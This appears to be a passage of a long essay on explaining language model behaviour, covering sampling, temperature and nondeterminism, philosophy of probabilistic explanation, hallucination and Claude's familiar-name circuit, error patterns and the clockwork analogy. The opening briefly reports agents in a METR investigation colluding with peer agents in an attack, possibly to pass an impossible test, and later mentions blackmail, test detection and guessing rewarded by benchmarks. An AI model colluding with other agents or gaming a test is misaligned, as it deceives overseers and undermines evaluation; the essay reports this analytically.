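Other questions, such as how training had produced this behaviour, were outside the investigation's scope, and more transcripts of the same events could not have settled them. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work together in some cases. An agent that wrote about helping its peers might have been following a habit learned in that training, or it might have worked out that cooperation was its best chance of passing an impossible test. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which could take weeks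 or months, should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

Another question is whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. Answering that requires new experiments, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents. So METR could not give copies of it a solvable task to see whether they would still join the attack, or examine its activations as it read the first message from another agent.

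## What varying outputs do to explanation

Even with a working copy of the model, METR could not have learned from a single run what the agents would do. A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and an agent can act differently. If a model could easily have given another answer, it is not obvious what explains the one it gave.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, separates several causes that people often confuse, three of which matter most here. In the notation used earlier, a model turns an input x into next-token probabilities f(x).

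| Source of variation | What differs between two runs | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random number that picks a token from f(x) | Fix the random numbers, or always take the likeliest token |
| Numerical differences | Tiny rounding errors in computing f(x) | Do the arithmetic in the same order every time |
| Wording or context | The input x itself | Save the exact input and use it again |

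### Drawing a token at random

The softmax formula turns the network's scores for the possible tokens, z₁, z₂, …, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …),

where T is the temperature. Suppose a model has read a list of 29 letters, and only three answers have scores high enough to matter. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
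|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| "29" | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| "31" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation. The lower temperature makes the model more consistent, but here it also halves the chance of the correct answer.

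Unlikely answers turn up if the model is asked the same question enough times. At a temperature of 1, each draw misses "31" with probability 0.91, so ten draws all miss it with probability 0.91¹⁰, or 0.39. The chance of seeing "31" at least once is therefore 61%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance is about 15%.

Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the set contains only "30" and "29", so the program would never write "31". An observer who saw only the outputs could not tell whether the network had given "31" almost no probability or the program had discarded it.

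To make the draw, a computer normally uses a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation whose results look random. In this example, a number below 0.67 would select "30", one between 0.67 and 0.91 would select "29", and anything higher would select "31". The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal supply a program that loads two copies of GPT-2, gives both the same seed, and checks that they write the same text.

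A standard transformer makes no random choices when it computes its scores, so the network doesn't pick a path of reasoning at random. A model's written reasoning may vary simply because the program draws each token of that reasoning too. Sampling therefore doesn't make the computation inside the network, which mechanistic researchers study, any less definite.

### Why temperature zero can still give different texts

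The formula divides by the temperature, so it fails when the temperature is zero. Programs that accept this setting usually skip the draw and take the token with the highest score. Users can't always set the temperature to zero; according to OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature they choose. Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next.

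Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but this can still happen.

The order in which numbers are added can depend on how busy the server is. A server saves time by processing many people's requests together in a batch, and its chips have many cores that work in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole list of numbers. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each list among several cores and combine their partial sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many others are processed with it.

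Usually this makes no difference, because the same token still has the highest score. But as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text can diverge.

Suppose one token's score is 0.001 higher than another's, and different rounding makes it 0.001 lower instead. If these are the only two candidates, the token's probability at a temperature of 1 falls from 50.025% to 49.975%, a change nobody would notice. Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the program then always picks the higher-scoring token, so the same negligible difference in rounding changes which token the model writes.

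### The Feynman experiment

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured how much a model's output can vary at temperature zero. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

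All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Other differences appeared later.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model's outputs vary because the number of requests a server processes together varies. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish, but according to the lab, the operations a model normally uses to produce text don't depend on that order. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. When they changed the number of rows they processed together, the result for a given row changed. A server would therefore give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't control what other people ask.

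The researchers then rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (rescaling, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 texts were then identical. This is strong evidence that the order of addition had caused the differences, because the weights and the prompt had not changed. The figure of 80 texts is less informative because it comes from one prompt and one model. Texts can also differ without disagreeing, as when one says Queens and another says New York City, which includes Queens.

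The fix made the server slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved its attention step.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to adopt this approach. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another approach, verifying tokens after the server has generated them, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines whether further training can help by widening the gap between the best token and the second best.

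*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips, as well as the number of requests in a batch, can change a model's answers even when it always picks the most likely token. The problem was worst for models that write long reasoning, because a small early difference can lead to a different argument and sometimes a different answer. Two laboratories that test the same weights on different hardware may therefore get different scores.

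These differences may be rare in ordinary use, however. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of requests to OpenAI's models with fixed seeds. The outputs diverged at only a few token positions, as one would expect if they differ only where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied.

Numerical differences also affect people who study internals, because they change the activations as well as the scores. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* investigates whether the activations change enough to alter what a probe reports, a question its researchers believe nobody had isolated before. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines token probabilities, including at temperatures above zero, where both rounding and random sampling affect the text.

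### When the input has changed

A model can receive different inputs when a person sends the same message twice. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund. Besides the customer's message, the model may read the company's refund policy, the customer's account history and a list of available tools. If somebody updates the policy, the input x changes even if the customer types the same words. Rewording the message also changes x.

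This variation comes from a change in the input, though it can look random to someone who records only the customer's message. The explanation should cover how that change affected the answer, and researchers can test for the effect with controlled experiments such as the one that equalised the prices in o3's shop. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording everything the model reads, along with its actions and the results its tools return. An engineer can then rerun a failure under the original conditions. A fixed seed alone is not enough, because a web page or database can still change.

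In agents, a small difference from any of these sources can grow. A few different tokens may lead the support agent to pass a case to a human instead of looking up the order. It then receives different information, which affects its next steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of departing from its usual course at each of 50 steps, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once.

### Philosophers on explaining chance events

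Philosophers of science debated whether anyone can explain a chance event long before language models existed. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Carl Hempel distinguished between explanations that deduce an event from a law of nature and those that rely on a statistical law. He thought an explanation must show that the event was to be expected, so one based on a statistical law must give the event a high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a patient, Jones, who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers. On Hempel's view, we can explain his recovery only if most people who take penicillin for the infection recover.

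On this view, we could perhaps explain why the model answered "30", but we could not explain "31" or most long texts. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the complete text has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, makes a similar objection with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. If the wheel is truly random, it would be odd to say that we can explain why it stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Each red stop is also as improbable as the black one, so Hempel would have to say that nobody can explain why the wheel landed on a particular red stop, although it had to land on one of them to stop on red.

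Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, also rejects Hempel's principle. He thinks an explanation should list the factors that change an event's probability. For the patient with the infection, these might be whether he took penicillin and whether the bacteria were resistant to it. We divide patients by such factors until no further factor changes the probability of recovery, give the probability for each group, and say which group the patient was in. The probability for his group can be low, and the same information explains the outcome whether or not he recovers. For GPT-4's counting, one relevant factor is whether the correct answer is a number that people often write.

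However, statistics alone may not show what causes what. If A causes both B and C, then B and C are correlated, just as they would be if B caused A and A caused C. According to the encyclopedia, Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms and asked instead for the physical processes and interactions that lead to an event.

Railton put mechanisms at the centre from the start. His main example is an atom of uranium-238, which on average lasts billions of years before it decays. The chance that a given atom will emit a particle in the next few seconds is almost zero, but some atoms do. Quantum theory describes how the particle can escape from the nucleus and gives the probability that it will. For a language model, an explanation of the same form would be:

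- At a temperature of 1, this model has a 9% chance of answering "31" to this prompt.
- The model received this prompt at a temperature of 1.
- So it had a 9% chance of answering "31".
- It did answer "31".

Railton also requires an account of the mechanism that the probability in the first line follows from. For uranium, quantum theory provides it. For the language model, softmax converts the scores into the 9% probability, but we would still need to know how the network computed the scores, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain.

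The last line only records what happened. Railton thinks that if the process is truly random, there is no further reason why this possibility came about and not another, and that asking for such a reason is asking for "chances without chance". He still includes the line because explanations of what happens next, such as the mark the particle leaves on a photographic plate, start from it. The same is true of a model's text. Once the program has drawn "31", it becomes part of the model's input, and we can explain the next token from there.

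### Whether a pseudo-random draw counts as chance

But Railton insists that chance can explain an event only if the event really happened by chance, and a pseudo-random generator is deterministic, since its seed fixes its results. If the answer was "31", the full explanation might be that the generator produced 0.95, which falls in the range for "31". That explanation has nothing to do with the letters. The same 0.95 would have selected "31" from any model that gave these three answers the same probabilities in the same order.

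Railton's reason for excluding such cases doesn't apply very well to language models. He objects to basing explanations on probabilities that only describe how often something happens and play no part in producing it. The model's 9% does play a part, because the program computes it and uses it to set the range of draws that select "31". If the number were larger, more draws would fall within that range.

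With the temperature at zero, the program never drew from the model's probabilities, so the eight texts that gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" resulted from the near-tie and the state of the server. The rate on that server was eight in 1,000, but it might have been different on a busier or quieter one.

According to the encyclopedia, a statistical theory may explain only the probability of an event and not the event itself. If so, little is lost for language models. A mechanism can explain the scores that lead a model to output "30" so often, while the reason it output "31" on a particular run lies mostly in the random number generator. Even after a serious failure, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, an engineer would usually learn more from finding out why the model gave that action a 9% chance than from recovering the seed. She could change the model to make the action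 less likely, whereas changing the seed would only move the failure to another run.

### Behaviour as a rate

For someone studying behaviour, "the model answers 30" is an incomplete claim. She would have to say that it gives that answer in about 67% of runs with a given prompt, temperature and other conditions. A single transcript shows that a model can do something, but not how often.

If the researcher can see the next-token probabilities, she can read off the 9% for "31" after a single run. This doesn't work for behaviour that takes many tokens, such as attempting blackmail, because a model can carry it out in too many different ways. She would have to run the model repeatedly and count how often the behaviour occurs.

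Suppose she runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than this bound, a run of n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

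| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. For ten, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. Someone who asked our imaginary model ten times to count and never saw "31" could rule out only rates above 26%, although the true rate is 9%. A model that passes 1,000 trials in a row could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses.

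The bound applies only under the conditions of the trials. If every trial uses the same prompt, the bound doesn't cover other prompts, so a claim about ordinary use needs prompts chosen at random from ordinary use. If the model detects that the trials are tests, the bound may not hold outside the trials.

The trials must also be able to produce different results. When Thinking Machines Lab held the order of addition constant, its 1,000 texts about Feynman were bound to be identical. If a researcher checked all of them for some error and found none, she would have only as much evidence as one trial provides.

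## What mistakes reveal about how a system works

A model can give different answers without being wrong, as Qwen3-235B did when it gave Feynman's birthplace sometimes as Queens and sometimes as New York City. Its answers can also vary and all be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. A model can also make nearly the same mistake every time. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, though the word has only one.

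The three birthdays look like guesses. Every miscount is too high, which suggests that something stable in the model produces the error. Researchers call any plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses a narrower term, confabulation, for answers that a model gives without supporting knowledge and that often contradict one another when someone repeats the question.

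Asking twice therefore catches some errors and misses others. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same paper, reports a test of four models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model declined to answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

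| Model | Right, one attempt | Wrong, one attempt | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the remaining errors must be ones the model made twice.

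### Whether a false answer is a malfunction

Dennett thought that malfunctions need a different kind of explanation from normal operation. To explain why a computer doesn't reply, we switch from talking about its program to the physical stance, and point out that it is unplugged or full of flood water.

A damaged chip that corrupted a model's numbers could explain a garbled reply. But when DeepSeek-V3 invented a birthday, we have no reason to think that its hardware failed or that the program made an arithmetic error. Dennett distinguished malfunctions from "design weaknesses and lapses", which cause predictions made from the intentional stance to fail. The chess engine that loses because it takes a queen offered as bait has a design weakness, even though every part of it works.

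Whether something counts as a weakness depends on what the system is for. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was continuing text outside the usual chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although nothing in the prompt identifies Batkin. This is reasonable by the standard of the original training objective, which was to predict text, because such a sentence probably does end with the name of a sport. If the finished product gave the same answer to a user who wanted to know about Batkin, it would be stating a falsehood with confidence, and that would be a failure even though nothing had malfunctioned.

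Dennett also observed that when a person does something we didn't expect, we first assume she lacked some information, and only later doubt her rationality. People explain false answers from language models the same way, by saying the model didn't know. This is often true, but it doesn't explain why the model answered anyway.

### The familiar-name circuit

Lindsey and colleagues, writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, looked for the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Asked about Batkin's sport as a chat assistant, Claude said it could find no record of him. They traced this reply with the same kind of graph they had used for the Dallas prompt.

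Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in Claude that are active by default, because the features that represent a conversation between a user and an assistant switch them on whatever the question is about. When Claude is asked which sport someone with an unfamiliar name plays, features for unfamiliar names add to their effect. Features related to sport push Claude towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

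The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words that suggested it was unsure, such as "Hypothetical".

Two questions about researchers show how the mechanism can go wrong.

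| Question about | Does Claude recognise the name? | Does it know the answer? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | No | Declines |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | "Basketball" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No | No | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Apparently not | Names a paper he didn't write |

Claude credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous image-recognition paper that other people wrote. In the first three rows, Claude either recognises the name and knows the answer or does neither, so a check on either could produce those replies. In the Karpathy row, Claude recognises the name but doesn't know the answer, and it answers anyway. The graph for this question contained some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question, though they were weaker. Weakening them further strengthened the "can't answer" features until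 Claude declined to name a paper. Strengthening them on the Batson question made Claude invent a paper.

This is good evidence that recognising a name helps to cause the false answer, but it isn't a complete explanation. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make Claude decline the Jordan question, although one might have expected it to. The researchers also had to change features by much more than they normally vary to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. If they are right about that part, Claude should also make the opposite mistake and decline questions it could have answered, because it doesn't recognise a name.

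### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues ask why a language model would invent facts. They argue that a good base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, would generate some false statements even if every statement in its training text were true.

They prove this by comparing generating a statement with judging one. Imagine a test that shows the model a true statement half the time, and otherwise a false one picked at random. Let E be the number of plausible false statements and V the number of valid ones. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/E. If m is the share of statements it misjudges, the rate at which it generates errors satisfies

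error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid is from those statements' share of the training text.

Suppose the model is asked for the birthday of someone its training text never mentioned, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. V is 1 and E is 364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as invalid. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so m is one half. Since it classifies no date as valid, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model picks a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

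Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often this will happen. If a birdwatcher has identified 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem subtracts corrections from this figure. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the corrections total two percentage points, which leaves a lower bound of 18% minus δ.

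The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, and the bound would allow this because δ would be large. Training a base model to predict text tends to make δ small. Later training can make δ large again, and should do so in a good assistant.

The mathematics also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala, in an earlier version of the theory, define a fact as anything that the source of the training text could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

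### Why guessing survives

Later training reduces hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues think it would reduce it further if developers didn't judge models mainly by how many questions they get right. A model that says "I don't know" usually scores zero, the same as for a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise its score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

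Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It reliably answers 60 correctly and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40, it will average 12 more right answers and 28 wrong ones. The table shows its expected score under different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines | Confidence needed to justify a guess |
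|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 60 | Any |
| 1 | 44 | 60 | Above 50% |
| 3 | −12 | 60 | Above 75% |
| 9 | −180 | 60 | Above 90% |

The last column comes from comparing the expected score of a guess with zero. If p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty for being wrong, the expected score is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust. In their experiment with four models, asking twice reduced wrong answers but also right ones, so a developer who looked only at the number of right answers would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the questions and adapted the method to it, asking twice improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without this help, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points,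 which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

The experiment shows which behaviour the usual scores reward. It is harder to establish how much of today's guessing those scores have caused, because developers have other reasons to want a model that answers. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their theory attributes much of the guessing to tests that the whole industry uses.

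### Two explanations of one invented paper

The statistical explanation concerns what training rewards, so it belongs to Marr's top level, while the circuit in Claude is part of an algorithm, his middle level. Knowing that Claude's training rewarded plausible guesses would not explain why it guessed about Karpathy and declined to guess about Batson. The circuit explains that difference, but only if we assume that a model without an answer can still supply a plausible one. Both explanations can therefore be true, and they fit together quite well, since later training seems to have given Claude a habit of declining, and something suppressed that habit when it answered about Karpathy.

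The statistical explanation also doesn't fully account for invented references. Most publications probably appear in the training text several times, for example in their authors' CVs and other papers' references, so the share that appear only once should be low. Yet language models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. Lindsey and colleagues can use the circuit to explain Claude's answer about Karpathy more specifically.

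### What patterns of error show

Researchers can also learn about the procedure a model uses from its mistakes, without examining the model's internals. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the problem the model was trained to solve, as biologists reason from the problems an animal must solve to survive. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that survives by burying thousands of seeds and finding them months later, so biologists would expect it to remember places better than a related bird that depends less on stored food, and it does. McCoy and colleagues likewise expected GPT-4 to do better when either the task or the answer was common.

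GPT-4's errors with the letter-shifting cipher fit this prediction. One coded message meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it perfectly when the shift was 13 letters, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12.

If GPT-4 had moved each letter separately and made occasional mistakes, it should have produced a nearly correct sentence with a few misspelled words. Instead it wrote a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Still, the sentence's first four words have the right number of letters and the fourth, "not", is correct, so GPT-4 hadn't ignored the message. It seems to have worked out something about the message and filled in the rest with likely English.

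*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) contains an even clearer example from GPT-4o, a later model. The researchers asked it to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places. The correct result is "rakibo zlmqwe", which is meaningless. GPT-4o explained the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". It got every letter of the second word right, including the wrap from c back to z, but turned the first into an English word. This suggests that both the decoding rule and a tendency to produce familiar words influenced the answer, which marking it simply as wrong would not show.

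A simple calculation shows how a model might combine the letters it has worked out with how common each possible answer is. Suppose the letters favour the correct answer over a more common one by 4 to 1, but the more common one is ten times as likely in ordinary text. A model that multiplies these odds will prefer the wrong answer by 10 to 4. If working more carefully raises the odds from the letters to 1,000 to 1, the model will prefer the correct answer by 100 to 1. GPT-4 may not work quite like this, and several algorithms could produce the same errors. But the calculation suggests that how common an answer is should matter less in models that work through a problem step by step.

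*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to measure one of these influences alone. The method is to give models random strings of letters and ask which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. Because the strings are meaningless, they give no reason to favour any shift, so a steady preference for one must come from the model.

### What reasoning models changed

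OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of their tests on an early version. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, and on the original tests it handled rare and common tasks about equally well. Its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. With the cipher, it ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

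Equal scores can hide a difference when a test is too easy, so the researchers made some of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with the letter i, so it had to compare at least the second letters. It now did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. They also counted the tokens o1 used while reasoning, which OpenAI reported even though it kept the reasoning text secret. In one task, o1 made acronyms from the first letter of each word, which is common, or from the second, which is rare. It scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which suggests that version was harder.

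These results support McCoy and colleagues' method more than they support any lasting claim about what language models can't do. Anyone who took the 2023 results as a permanent limit would have been wrong about rare tasks within about a year, and o1 is now an old model too. The method predicted both the improvement and the remaining errors, because o1's training rewarded correct reasoning and probably also included a lot of text prediction.

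### Competence and performance

A language model may make mistakes like these even if it understands what it is doing, though people often conclude that it doesn't. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a knowledgeable one who fails from anxiety. They say that psychologists use the distinction both to discount people's successes and to excuse their failures, while those who study language models use it almost only to discount successes.

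DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" can plausibly be excused, because the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares failures of this kind to limits of perception and argues that they reveal little about a model's ability to reason. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, spells the word out letter by letter and finds one D.

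This excuse doesn't cover every miscount. If GPT-4 had miscounted only because it lacked access to the letters, it should have had as much trouble with lists of 30 as with lists of 29. To excuse a failure, one has to identify an obstacle that fits the pattern of errors, and preferably show that the model succeeds without it. Otherwise one could explain away any failure by saying that the ability was hidden.

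Critics have questioned whether the distinction applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports an objection by Katzir, who noted that people can often correct their language mistakes if they have more time, but said that extra time and resources don't help a language model. Reasoning models have weakened this objection because they use extra tokens to solve harder problems. The objection still partly applies to the example of DeepSeek-R1. That model had further training, so its success doesn't prove that DeepSeek-V3 already had the ability.

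Better evidence comes from changing the instructions without changing the weights. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts containing a strategy for the task improved models' decoding most for uncommon shifts. It suggests that the prompts explained what to do when a letter goes past the end of the alphabet. Models that improve this way had more ability than their earlier answers showed, but needed help to use it.

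Other researchers look for competence in a model's probabilities or activations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a base model may fail a false-belief test because it can't reply in the required format, but still give the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) reports that measurements of models' internals suggested more knowledge of language than their answers did. Evidence from activations needs careful interpretation, because probes trained on them can succeed even when the network's weights are random.

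*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from models' errors. It says that models' systematic mistakes with language, unlike people's, have no straightforward explanation, and suggests that models may produce good answers by steps unlike human understanding. Tokens and the commonness of an answer do explain some errors, but they don't always excuse them. If a model decodes a message by filling in likely English, that explains why it failed, but it also means that its earlier successes depended partly on the messages being likely.

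How much a failure matters therefore depends on which ability someone has claimed for the system. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a woman, Maha, who might find her way by following a rule about when to turn right. If one of the turns is blocked, or she is in another city, the rule fails. Her mistake would be good evidence that she doesn't know the layout of the streets, but no evidence that she can't follow directions. Claude's answer about Karpathy is similar. Someone who had asked only about Jordan and Batkin might have concluded that Claude could tell what it knew. It could at least tell a familiar name from an unfamiliar one, which usually gives the same result.

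## The clockwork analogy

People who learn that Claude answered a question about Karpathy because it recognised his name may conclude that Claude is only clockwork. They usually mean that it follows fixed steps, that it understands nothing, and that someone who took it apart could see how it works. All three are true of a clock. Gentner's account of analogy suggests that someone who accepts the comparison because a language model follows fixed steps will tend to assume the other two are true of it as well. But one of these can be true of a system without the others.

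### Animals, people and mills

Alberts (2020) remarks in *Not cheating on the Turing Test* that people throughout Western history have tried to understand the mind through the most advanced technology of their day. In the seventeenth century, that included clockwork. René Descartes compared animals to automata, the self-moving figures that craftsmen built, and denied that animals think. In 1637 he wrote that people might build a machine that uttered words, but that it could never arrange them to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said. A century later, the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie extended the comparison to people in *Man a Machine* (1747). He still held that people think, because he believed that suitably organised matter could.

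Calling something a machine therefore doesn't show whether it understands, unless we already assume that machines can't. Descartes's prediction that machines couldn't hold a conversation has also failed, since chat assistants reply sensibly to most of what people say to them. Anyone who shares his view of machines now needs a different test for thought.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the best-known argument that clockwork cannot think in his *Monadology* of 1714. He imagined a machine built to think and perceive, enlarged until we could walk into it as we would into a windmill. He argued that we would find only parts pushing one another inside, and nothing that would explain a perception. He concluded that we should look for perception in something simple, without parts, and not in a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* quotes the passage in full.

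He used the mill in several other texts, sometimes along with a watch. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, finds roughly the same reasoning in all of them:

1. A machine works only through the sizes, shapes and motions of its parts.
2. Nobody can explain perception or thought in those terms.
3. If a machine did perceive or think, its nature would have to explain how.
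4. So machines do not perceive or think.

According to Lodge, the mill only illustrates how little there is to build a mechanical explanation from, and isn't itself a premise. The argument depends on the claim that nobody can explain perception mechanically, which Leibniz said little to defend. Duncan writes in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is unclear just how the argument works. Lodge reads Duncan as saying that Leibniz relies on our intuition that no such explanation is conceivable. But people may fail to conceive of an explanation merely because nobody has thought of it yet. Leibniz himself wrote in 1702 that such a failure proves nothing if the difficulty is only one of imagination.

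The encyclopedia offers a reading that gives Leibniz a stronger argument. When someone smells cabbage while looking at a green wall, a single "I" has both experiences. Leibniz thought that only something indivisible could unite many things in this way, and matter is always divisible. A materialist would deny that whatever unites them has to be indivisible.

One can also object that Leibniz's visitor looks at the wrong level. Suppose the machine adds numbers. A visitor who watched one cog push another wouldn't see any addition, but the machine would still be adding. To find the addition, she would have to work out that each wheel's position stands for a digit, and that a full turn of one wheel moves the next wheel on by one digit. If she decided from the cogs alone that the machine wasn't adding, she would, in Marr's terms, be concluding from its implementation that it had no algorithm.

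This is a good reply if "thought" means carrying out a procedure. It doesn't show that a machine could have experiences, because a complete account of the procedure might leave those out too. It also doesn't answer the argument about unity, since a machine still has parts however one describes it.

### A machine for writing Latin verse

In 1845 Londoners could pay a shilling to see a clockwork machine produce Latin verse. John Clark, a printer from Somerset who also repaired clocks, had spent 13 years building the machine, which he called the Eureka. An operator pulled a rope, the machine played the National Anthem, and a line of verse appeared letter by letter in a row of small windows. One line was "Impia verba domi conjungunt crimina mala", roughly "wicked words at home connect evil crimes".

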